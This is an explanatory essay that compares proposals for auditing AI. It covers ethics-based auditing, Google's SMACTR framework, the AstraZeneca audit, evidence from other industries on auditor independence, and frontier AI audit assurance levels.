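# Ethics-based auditing compared with other proposals for auditing AI, from SMACTR to frontier developers

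## What ethics-based auditing is and which proposals it built on

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a procedure for checking whether an organisation that builds or uses AI systems keeps to ethical principles that go beyond the law. Mökander and Floridi, both then at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out the idea in a short commentary, *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (February 2021). Jakob Mökander later developed the proposal in further papers and a doctoral thesis.

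By then more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and universities, had published guidelines for ethical AI. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), who give the fullest account of EBA in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, note that the guidelines broadly agree on five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. But adoption was voluntary, and companies had few tools for turning a principle like "justice" into something anyone could check.

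Mökander and Floridi cite two groups that had proposed audits as a remedy the year before. A team based mostly at Google designed an audit for a company's own staff to run, and a large group of researchers from industry and academia called for outside auditors. Later work moved further towards outside auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) drew lessons for AI from external audits in other industries, and more recent proposals concern frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

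### Audits and auditors

An audit is a structured check of how an organisation or a system behaves against a stated standard, called the baseline. The organisation being audited is the auditee. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) traces modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors. He says an audit of AI needs a baseline that exists before the audit starts and an auditor who works independently of the auditee. An internal audit team can be independent in this sense if it sits outside the regular chain of command.

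Almost any standard can serve as the baseline for an audit. The current international guidance, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), lists both statutory requirements and an organisation's own policies as possible criteria. Comparing what a company does with its ethics principles is therefore an audit in the ordinary sense. Publishing the principles doesn't count as an audit because nobody has yet made that comparison. Certification is also different because it ends in an official document from a third party, whereas an organisation may audit itself for internal purposes only.

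In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues define the three conventional types of audit, which differ in who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner of the company, or someone the partner hires, examines them, typically to check that the company is keeping to the contract. For example, a public agency buying a facial recognition product might check it for bias. In a third-party audit, an "ostensibly independent" body examines the products, typically against standards set in advance.

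One of the third-party examples in *Outsider Oversight* is a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018. Raji and colleagues warn that a consultant hired by the auditee may be called a third party and still not provide external oversight, because the auditee pays the fee.

Other authors define third-party audits more strictly. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) reserve the term "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the auditee. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the same definition, so it counts the "big four" accounting firms as second parties when a developer hires them. The Myanmar assessment would also be a second-party audit under this definition. But the stricter definition includes some people whom convention excludes. Costanza-Chock,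 Raji and Buolamwini count the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of criminal risk scores as a third-party audit, while *Outsider Oversight*, which Raji also co-wrote, says such journalism is not conventionally an audit.

A company can call an audit "third-party" even if it chose and paid the auditors. The recruitment company pymetrics hired academics to examine its candidate-screening software, and they inspected its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company then marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

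### Two proposals from 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presented SMACTR, a framework for internal audits named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. All the authors except Inioluwa Deborah Raji worked at Google. Under SMACTR, a dedicated team of employees audits a product before launch, checking the engineering process against "declared ethical expectations", such as the company's own AI principles.

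They chose employees because outside auditors usually reach a system after it has begun to affect people, and see only its outputs, since companies guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. An internal team can also see the data and models, early enough for management to abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues knew that critics found AI principles vague and short on accountability, but they argued that until more formal and universal standards exist, a company's principles at least describe what it has set out to do. An auditor can then treat each way of falling short of those principles as a risk to analyse. They also wanted this evaluation kept separate from ordinary quality assurance, because an AI system can pass every engineering test and still break the company's ethical commitments, just as a power plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting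 its surroundings.

An internal audit, however, reports mainly to the company. Three months later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) praised SMACTR as valuable work on internal auditing and took the perspective of outsiders, such as users, regulators, academics and rival developers, who want to know whether a company's statements are true.

Their case starts from the weakness of principles, which do not bind anyone and often leave it unclear what action they require. People can also interpret the same principle differently, so agreement on the wording can hide deeper disagreement. Most important for auditing, people outside a company can rarely see enough to judge whether it acts on its principles, so they cannot hold it to account when it does not. Brundage and colleagues draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because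 of the technologies, laws and institutions that surround flying, not the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

Brundage and colleagues want developers to make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. An outsider can test little in a company's promise to respect privacy, but if the company states what level of privacy protection its translation service guarantees, a user with sensitive documents can ask for the evidence. This standard is looser than mathematical proof because evidence only makes a claim more or less likely, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all. They also keep a role for principles, since a developer that publishes a principle concedes that it is a fair criterion for judging the developer's conduct. The reasoning behind SMACTR is similar.

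Much of the evidence is confidential, and some of it with good reason: it may contain commercial secrets, personal data or details that would help someone misuse a system. This is where Brundage and colleagues bring in the outside auditor, who would get privileged and secured access to such material and report whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness are accurate. They describe at least four forms that auditing could take:

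- an independent body audits developers, with government backing for its power to police and sanction;
- several agencies carry out the audit entirely within a government;
- a private expert organisation, or a group of them, does the work;
- the company audits itself and then publishes some or all of the results.

They do not choose between these. They recommend that a coalition of stakeholders set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The task force would look for suitable first applications, find ways to handle intellectual property, and balance standardisation against the pace of technological change. They are unsure whether licensing auditors would be feasible in such a varied field, and they leave open who should pay. The proposal is more a research agenda than a design for third-party auditing, though its purpose is clear. They also insist that private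 auditors should complement government regulation, not replace it.

### Dropping "regulations" from the definition

Brundage and colleagues define auditing as a structured process of assessing an organisation's present or past behaviour for consistency with "relevant principles, regulations, or norms". Mökander and Floridi define ethics-based auditing in nearly the same words, with two important changes. They replace the organisation with an "entity", which can mean a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, and they omit regulations, leaving "relevant principles or norms".

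The omission of regulations looks deliberate. Mökander includes them when he defines AI auditing in general in his 2023 review. His doctoral thesis, Mökander (2023), *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, gives EBA an even narrower baseline of "predefined ethics principles". Mökander and Floridi explain in their commentary that EBA is about the ethical demands on an organisation that remain once it has met its legal duties.

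Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a companion paper with the same main title, call EBA a "soft" yet "formal" mechanism that goes beyond legal compliance. It is soft because no law requires it, and formal because the organisation officially states and documents it. The argument for it is that a lawful decision may still deserve scrutiny. Mökander later gave the example of Clearview AI, which collected billions of images from social media without users' consent to train its facial recognition system. He thought it was unclear whether the company had broken the law, but evident that it had violated customers' and citizens' expectations.

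Mökander and colleagues allow EBA to use any predefined set of principles that is coherent and justifiable, whether it comes from the European Commission's expert group, the OECD or the organisation itself. They think it naive to expect moral philosophers to settle their disagreements before anyone builds a system. Under this approach, a company could pass an audit against principles that require little of it. Mökander and colleagues accept that EBA does not guarantee morally good outcomes, but argue that a company that has to state its principles publicly will find it harder to get away with "ethics shopping", the habit of picking principles to fit existing behaviour. That seems right, but it depends on someone outside the company reading the principles and objecting.

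### How EBA is meant to work

Mökander and colleagues combine three kinds of audit. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind a system's decisions, a code audit reviews the source code, and an impact audit investigates the effects of the outputs. For a system that scores loan applications, an auditor would find out why it rejects applicants, read its source code, and check how often it rejects applicants from different groups. Management remains responsible for the system. The auditor verifies what the organisation claims about its systems and processes, and makes sure there is enough documentation to answer questions from authorities or the people affected.

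The February 2021 commentary contained five requirements for a good procedure. The longer paper, published that July, has seven, with traceability and accountability as the additions. An EBA procedure should be:

- holistic, treating the AI system as one part of a larger arrangement of people, organisations and technology;
- traceable, with a record of who was responsible for which decision;
- accountable, so that unethical conduct leads to proportionate sanctions;
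- strategic, meaning that ethical values fit the organisation's policies and incentives;
- dialectic, a constructive exchange in which the auditor sees to it that people ask and answer the right questions;
- continuous, because systems and their effects change after launch;
- a driver of re-design, with findings that feed into the next version.

Mökander and colleagues call the list aspirational and doubt that any organisation will satisfy all of it at once. Two of the items are also in tension with the auditor's independence, since an auditor who works closely and continuously with the system's owners may grow lenient. Mökander and colleagues recognise this risk and propose that both the auditor and the owner lose their licences when a system fails. They do not explain how that would work in a voluntary scheme, where nobody needs a licence.

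Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing, in four groups. The conceptual constraints are permanent, and organisations can only manage them. For instance, several definitions of fairness exclude one another, so no audit can show that a system is fair in every sense. Technical constraints, such as test environments that may not predict how a system behaves in the real world, may ease with further research. Economic and social constraints arise from people's incentives, including the incentive to cheat. The longer paper gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated exhaust emissions during official tests. Organisational and institutional constraints include a lack of necessary information. If nobody has recorded which applicants belong to a protected group, the auditor cannot tell whether the system puts that group at a disadvantage.

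In 2021, Mökander and colleagues claimed potential benefits for ethics-based auditing, such as greater public trust and earlier discovery of harm. They based these claims on argument and examples of existing tools. Two years later, Mökander found that empirical research had still not substantiated the claims for AI auditing or the claims against it.

EBA is voluntary and the auditee may choose the principles, but it is not meant to be self-assessment. The auditor must work independently of day-to-day management, whether it is a government body, an outside contractor, an industry association or a special unit within the organisation. A checklist that a company fills in itself can form only part of the procedure. Mökander and colleagues had doubts about the objectivity of internal audits and of audits by professional services firms. They favoured a public arrangement in which regulators authorise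 independent agencies to conduct EBA but keep "supreme sanctioning power". Mökander and Axente likewise wanted policymakers to create an independent body to oversee EBA.

This position is hard to reconcile with the restriction to voluntary principles. If a state agency audits a company against an ethical principle and the state can punish the company for the result, the principle works much like a regulation. Mökander and colleagues nearly admit this when they write that EBA is infeasible without either strong regulatory compulsion or the cooperation of the system's owner.

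### One proposal and a family of proposals

In his 2023 review, Mökander sorts audits into technical, legal and ethics-based approaches according to the baseline they use. Technical audits check a system against technical specifications, such as a required level of accuracy or robustness. Legal audits check it against the law; one research group, for example, devised a procedure for detecting unlawful price discrimination. Ethics-based audits use voluntary ethics principles. Mökander's examples of these include the SMACTR paper, which he cites as an audit in collaboration with the technology provider, and an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, which hired an outside auditor in 2021.

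SMACTR appeared a year before the commentary on EBA. If SMACTR counts as ethics-based auditing, then EBA is both a specific proposal, with seven criteria and 16 constraints, and a name for a family of proposals that includes earlier ones. Only some of the audits that Brundage and colleagues had in mind belong to this family, such as an audit of whether a developer keeps to its own fairness principle. Their definition also covers audits of compliance with regulations, which would not be ethics-based.

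Ethics-based auditing also includes audits quite unlike those in the 2021 papers. Mökander divides ethics-based audits into collaborative ones, which aim to provide assurance, and adversarial ones, in which independent investigators probe a system without access to its source code to expose harms. An adversarial audit can hardly be "dialectic" in the sense of the seven criteria, which requires the auditor and owner to work together.

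Mökander also grants that the three baselines are not sharply separated. Auditors use technical methods to gather evidence of legal compliance, and a system usually has to be lawful and robust before anyone would call it ethical. For example, a test of whether a recruitment system rejects women more often than men produces the same figures whether auditors are checking the system against a statute or a company's promise of fairness.

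The baseline does not specify what the auditor examines. In a technical audit, the auditor examines an AI system's code, data, internal workings or outputs. A process audit uses documents and interviews to study how the organisation works, without testing its systems. Mökander found active research on both technology-oriented and process-oriented auditing but little exchange between the two, and argued that a good procedure needs elements of each. For example, researchers can test a system's outputs without the developer's approval and may discover that it discriminates. To learn why, they may have to look at how the company assembled its training data and what checks it ran before release.

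## How audits against a company's own principles are carried out

SMACTR combines the interviews and documents of a process audit with technical tests of the product. Raji and colleagues explain the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients and has adopted five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, safety, accountability, and privacy. Company X audits two client projects, a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to some existing tools.

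### The five stages of SMACTR

During scoping, the product team gives the auditors a statement of the principles it has to meet and a description of what the product should do. The auditors hardly touch the system at this stage. They look at its intended uses and at similar products elsewhere, and consider whom it could harm. This stage produces two documents, an ethical review of the use case and a social impact assessment that sets out the possible harms and their severity. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The worst outcome for the photo booth is a customer who feels excluded or dissatisfied, while an error by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or separate a family.

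In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built what by interviewing engineers and managers and reviewing existing records of the product's development. They produce a map of the people involved, an overview of the engineering, and a report or transcripts of the interviews. The interviews are meant to bring out what performance figures omit, such as the team's value judgments. For example, someone on the team has usually decided, without saying so, whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case.

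The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in safety engineering. They list the ways the design could foreseeably fail and work out the consequences of each, so that the company can prevent the failure or prepare for it. Aerospace and medical device companies have long used FMEA, but Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied it to the ethical risks of large-scale AI products. False alarms from the screening tool overwhelm staff and may break up families that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The smile detector fails autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs.

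**Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to make sure they have the documents they need. The product team should supply two of them. A model card describes how the team built a model, what it is for and how it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and where it came from. If documents are missing, the auditors can require the product team to write them or do so themselves. The second option is risky because the auditors then assess their own work. In the photo booth case, the model card lists treating a smile as a sign of happiness as a possible misuse of the detector. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used for the detector, are 45 or younger.

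In the testing stage, the auditors start with the risks that ranked highest in the FMEA and feed the system inputs they expect to cause failures. They test the smile detector with images designed to cause errors. They give the screening tool a range of user profiles and vary details that correlate with race or socioeconomic status, to see whether it has learned a bias.

The auditors then draw up an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They estimate likelihood from the tests, and severity from the social impact assessment and interviews. Both of Company X's products risk violating the privacy principle, because one uses data about children and the other uses faces. The smile detector also risks violating the fairness principle, because it performs worse for some under-represented groups.

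*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts SMACTR for medicine and gives a numerical example of ranking failures. In an audit of a system that detects hip fractures, the auditors scored each failure's severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death) and its frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They combined these scores into a "risk priority number". Auditors normally also score how easily staff would detect the failure, but these auditors left that score out because most of the failures were hard to detect and would have scored nearly the same.

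The number helps auditors decide which risks to deal with first, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is arbitrary and does not measure safety. They advise against setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. Raji and colleagues were more hopeful about thresholds. They expected engineers to ask how close a classifier's performance must be across groups, and suggested that ethics auditing could develop standards for tolerable risk, as safety engineering has. They did not propose any figures, so the company still has to decide how much unfairness to accept.

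In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles from the first stage and update the risk analysis. Together with the engineers, they write a plan for reducing the risks. They also compile an "algorithmic design history file", which collects the documents from the whole audit so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The audit team's final report summarizes this file. The idea comes from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to keep a design history file with evidence of each design step, including reviews, tests and changes.

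Company X can approve the photo booth after some changes. The engineers might retrain the detector on more diverse faces, leave the smile trigger off until the customer agrees to it on screen, and add a privacy notice. The screening tool is a harder case, and Company X may delay or cancel the project while it looks further into the ethics of the use case and asks whether its team could make such a system safe enough.

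Raji and colleagues made up both the clients and the test results, so the two cases explain the procedure but are not evidence that it works. In the child-abuse case, the most serious concerns are visible at the scoping stage, before any testing. The procedure also sets no rule for how bad the results must be before the company cancels a product. The auditors present their findings to the company's leadership, and an audit stops a launch only if the leadership acts on them.

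Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share the company's interests, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They note that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a larger system of required checks. They do not say how a company should choose which products to audit. They also expect audits to conflict with the way companies build AI, because fast, iterative development leaves less documentation than development in the industries they borrowed from, and an audit is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

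### Evidence of SMACTR in use

No company appears to have published an account of running SMACTR on one of its own products. The clearest evidence of its use comes from medicine, where Liu and colleagues kept the five stages but focused the audit on patient safety and fair access to good care rather than a developer's declared principles. They expect hospital staff as well as developers to run audits. A hospital usually can't retrain a system it has bought, but it can add human checks, limit the system's use or withdraw it.

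The hip-fracture audit by Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is a completed example of this approach. The auditors had access to the model, its test data and documents about its development. They found several barriers to clinical use, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022). One was a drop in sensitivity, the share of real fractures the system detects, at the threshold chosen in advance. They also found conditions under which the system failed repeatedly. Liu and colleagues show a case where it missed an extremely obvious fracture, an error a human expert would be unlikely to make.

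Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022), in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, proposed another medical audit, of DERM, a commercial system from Skin Analytics that an NHS trust in Birmingham used to triage patients with suspected skin cancer. They planned to take DERM through the SMACTR stages at the trust and to interview the people involved about whether the audit helped them find safety problems. Their abstract is a protocol and contains no results.

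*Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a literature review, describes recommended audit steps that closely follow SMACTR. It finds no agreed guidance on who should be on the audit team and no formal requirement for how often to audit.

The medical audits provide some evidence that the procedure can uncover faults in a real system, but they use a different baseline, so little can be concluded from them about auditing a company against its own principles.

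### The AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca commissioned an audit against its own principles and let researchers observe it. The company has more than 76,000 employees and uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit.

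AstraZeneca published its principles in November 2020. They require its use of data and AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A compliance document broke these down into more specific commitments, such as using "robust, inclusive datasets". The company also wrote a handbook for developers and set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI.

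AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the audit, which an outside firm carried out in the last quarter of 2021. A non-disclosure agreement prevents Mökander from naming the firm, but in his doctoral thesis he describes it as a leading professional services firm. The work combined a governance audit of the company's structures and processes with in-depth audits of selected projects that developed or used AI. In both parts, the auditors interviewed staff and reviewed documents but did not examine any source code, datasets or model outputs.

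Mökander and Floridi sat in on weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them more than once. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and they acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report what the sponsor wants to hear. Several findings are unflattering to AstraZeneca, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. Staff also asked Mökander for advice during the audit, and he writes in his thesis that he pointed them to sources instead of giving his own opinion.

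The first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted, "We are not doing any AI projects". AstraZeneca used examples instead of a definition to set the scope, which included an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial but not a routine statistical test in data analysis.

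This helped developers work out whether the principles applied to them, but it did not give the company a full list of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on AstraZeneca's business units to identify and select projects for the in-depth audits. That seems a serious weakness, since a unit could leave out its most troublesome project, deliberately or not, though Mökander and Floridi do not allege that any unit did.

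AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently, and each had developed its own arrangements for governing AI. The research division built many of its own systems and tended to think of risk in terms of patients. The commercial division mostly used data analytics software to support other work, and tended to think of risk in financial or contractual terms. Mökander and Floridi suggest checking compliance with the same procedure everywhere, but adapting the more open-ended questions about risk to each division. But a shared procedure only helps if people know the standard. AstraZeneca had spent more than six months writing its principles and another year introducing them, yet parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place.

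The auditors asked how AstraZeneca's teams had collected and processed their training data, but neither the auditors nor the company had full access to this information for systems from outside vendors. "We don't have access to that data," one participant said, and suggested asking the external partner. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that holds only its own systems to its principles may end up outsourcing sensitive projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions and contracts.

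The auditors measured whether teams had followed good practice in software development and had safeguards in place, rather than scoring how ethical each system was. They preferred open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, to a yes-or-no checklist. Mökander and Floridi found these discussions the most productive part of the audit, and concluded that metrics are mainly useful for prompting ethical deliberation and informing design choices. Using metrics this way may well help developers, but it makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the company has improved.

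The prospect of the audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles and led business areas to develop ways to show that they were following them. Some employees thought preparing for the audit was taking up too much attention. Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of auditing, and did not measure whether the audit changed how AstraZeneca's AI systems behaved.

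The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. About four full-time staff also worked on introducing AI governance across the company during 2020 and 2021. Mökander and Floridi consider the audit "relatively light-touch", and technical tests would presumably have made it more expensive. They argue that audits are still worth paying for because a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in the testing phase than in the design phase. That comparison doesn't quite fit this audit, since the auditors did not examine any software.

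### What a process audit can establish

Some AstraZeneca employees were puzzled that the auditors asked only about assumptions and documentation. "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" one said. Mökander and Floridi defend this focus on process by arguing that people can understand a technology through its design and intended goals, even when its inner workings are opaque. They add that a process audit requires less access to proprietary data than a code audit. They also argue that better processes improve a company's future systems, and that auditors and developers can improve those processes together without assigning blame.

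The last argument is the strongest, because a SMACTR audit examines one product and so would probably not have revealed that whole parts of AstraZeneca were unaware of the compliance document. The argument about access is weaker in this case, because AstraZeneca had hired the auditors and could have shown them its code and data under a confidentiality agreement.

Lack of access is an obstacle to auditing systems from suppliers, and it would hamper a SMACTR audit too. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that SMACTR assumes cooperative access to engineers and design documents. The researchers had only part of the social network's code, and they produced a list of dead ends instead of the maps and documents that a SMACTR audit would have produced.

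Testing can get around part of this obstacle. Liu and colleagues give access to the full training data low priority, because errors on the training data often have little to do with errors in use. They think an auditor can get most of the benefit of seeing a model's code by running new cases through the model and checking the outputs. If AstraZeneca's suppliers had allowed such tests, the auditors could have learned something about how the systems treated different groups of patients without seeing the training data.

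Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that a process audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but is "fundamentally unable" to verify the effects that self-learning AI systems may have over time. The problem is broader, since a company can have good processes and still build a system that misses an obvious fracture. AstraZeneca's auditors could check whether a team had a procedure for testing fairness, but not whether the resulting system was fair.

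A technical audit before launch also does not fully capture a system's effects over time. SMACTR's tests measure how a system performs at the time of the audit, but Raji and colleagues note that real-world data can differ from the data used in development, and that people may use a product in ways its designers did not intend. They therefore suggest continuing adversarial tests after launch. Liu and colleagues include planning the next audit in their procedure, with the earlier risk scores used for comparison.

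## Who audits, what they may see and who learns the result

AstraZeneca hired its own auditors, and its business units picked the projects for in-depth review. The auditors may have done careful work, but an outsider has little way of telling. *Outsider Oversight* deals with this problem. Raji and colleagues compare 13 audit schemes, most of them run under US federal agencies, that cover such things as organic food labels, nursing homes and company accounts. They sort the differences between the schemes into five design features:

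- the choice of target and scope;
- the auditor's independence, which depends on who selects and pays the auditor and for how long;
- the auditor's access to information, and protection against retaliation;
- professional standards for auditors, such as training and accreditation;
- action after the audit, including publication of the results.

They then look to research on other industries for evidence on each feature. They admit that their selection is incomplete and that the features may interact. For example, access may help only if the auditor is also independent.

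### Choosing and paying the auditor

The strongest evidence concerns who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors had been reporting emissions just below the legal limit at plants that typically exceeded it. Auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. The trial also assigned auditors to plants at random and had some of their readings checked, so the source of payment may not explain the whole effect.

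Raji and colleagues cite similar patterns in car inspections. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. Emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail.

Familiarity also seems to make auditors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before, and that better-trained teams found more violations. The analysis is observational, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat trial, but it supports the worry that the continuous dialogue in ethics-based auditing could make auditors lenient. However, an auditor who stays longer learns how the company works, and the evidence on mandatory rotation is mixed.

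Nevertheless, in all six established third-party schemes in the survey that use private auditors, the auditee selects and pays the auditor, who must be accredited. Raji and colleagues would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose AI auditors, or a central fund to pay them. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The board would monitor AI auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could discipline auditors, require them to rotate and forbid them to sell other services to their auditees.

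### Scope, access and publication

Raji and colleagues want auditors to ask narrow questions. An auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates the disparate treatment provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. They suggest existing law as an obvious place to start, whereas Mökander and Floridi left regulations out of their definition. Raji and colleagues prefer narrow questions because voluntary audits of companies' environmental and social records have used such vague standards that a certificate may mean little. They also expect broad "ethics audits" to be expensive, especially for start-ups.

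To find targets, they propose a national incident reporting system where people could file complaints about algorithms. Complaints about nursing homes have predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods report street problems less often than others, so a regulator that relied only on complaints would overlook some of those most at risk.

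Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Every scheme in their survey gives auditors some confidential information, while outside investigators of AI have faced legal threats, such as the cease-and-desist letter Facebook sent to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system. Raji and colleagues reject trade secrets as a reason to refuse access, because a company can give access without handing over its model. In the US government's face recognition tests, for example, companies run their own models through an interface that the testers specify.

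Letting the auditee set the terms of access is also risky. An analysis of PwC's factory monitoring found that the accounting firm's audits had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand.

The evidence on professional standards is more mixed. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But very detailed rules can encourage box-ticking. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* left open whether licensing AI auditors was feasible. Raji and colleagues favour accreditation by a professional body, because licensing has shown mixed effects on quality in studies and tends to reduce the number of practitioners. They would open accreditation to journalists, law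 firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

Finally, they propose a register of audit results. Every audit would produce a report, with a summary available either to everyone or only to vetted people. This would prevent a company from using a non-disclosure agreement to hide a bad result. Publication does not always improve behaviour. One study found that businesses complied better with food safety rules when inspectors had to disclose their findings, but others found no effect.

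### Three audits under the auditee's control

According to Raji and colleagues, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, determines scope and access, and has to do little afterwards. On these grounds, they criticise two audits in the hiring industry, one of pymetrics and one of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews. The AstraZeneca audit can be judged by the same criteria.

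| | HireVue | pymetrics | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The consultancy ORCAA, hired by HireVue | Academics, funded by pymetrics | A professional services firm, hired by AstraZeneca |
| Scope | HireVue controlled it | pymetrics helped frame the questions | Business units selected the projects for in-depth audits |
| Access | Documents on one candidate assessment | Source code and tests on biased data | Interviews and documents |
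| Publication | Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement | A contract restricted what the auditors could share | Two researchers published a study, without naming the firm |

HireVue's audit fits the warning best, because the auditors did not independently evaluate the company's data or models, and the company handled publicity about the results. The academics who audited pymetrics saw much more, but the company still influenced the audit's questions. AstraZeneca's audit also looks like a first-party audit with hired staff, although the company let in observers, who published unflattering findings.

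The AstraZeneca audit can still be useful. Mökander and Floridi value collaboration because it changes practice. Raji and colleagues say they mean to show why society cannot rely on internal audits alone, not to disparage them. The two positions are compatible if a company uses a collaborative audit to improve itself and does not advertise it as independent proof.

Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors can favour problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness and diverting attention from privacy, misinformation and whether their products work at all. A friendly conversation between auditor and auditee may not correct this narrow focus, because the people the product affects take no part in it.

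### Auditing frontier AI developers

Early proposals for frontier AI included the same features. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) gave their criteria for external scrutiny the acronym ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries to a model will miss faults. They wanted auditors to see the model's internal workings and information about how the developer built it.

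*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal so far. Its definition of an audit keeps the idea of verifiable claims from the 2020 report, which Miles Brundage also led. In a frontier AI audit, a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. For both tasks, the auditor has "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verifying means confirming something specific, such as how much computing power a training run used, while evaluating is broader and includes measuring what a model can do.

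The auditors would judge a company by its own safety and security policies, by applicable regulations and by industry best practices. Only the company's own policies resemble the baseline of ethics-based auditing. The subject matter also differs, since Brundage and colleagues name misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They limit the proposal to developers whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art and who do not release the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

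They want auditors to examine the whole company. A model that does well in a test may still be dangerous because an outsider could steal it or because managers ignore warnings. It can also cause harm inside the company before public release. The audits would therefore cover software, computing hardware and governance, combining the kind of process audit that AstraZeneca commissioned with the technical tests that audit left out.

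Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes the rigour of the audit, not the safety of the company, so a company could do badly in an audit at a high AAL.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers.
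- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less reason to take the company's word. It also assesses risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- **AAL-3** would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and take in more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to run early pilots.
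- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, as well as honest error. It is not feasible yet either, and they expect pilots of it to come after those of AAL-3.

Higher assurance levels take longer and cost more because auditors check more things for themselves. Most of the audits described so far assume that the auditee may make errors but won't deceive the auditor, and Volkswagen's emissions software shows how badly that assumption can fail. Even at AAL-2, it seems, readers would still have to trust that the company had not hidden anything important.

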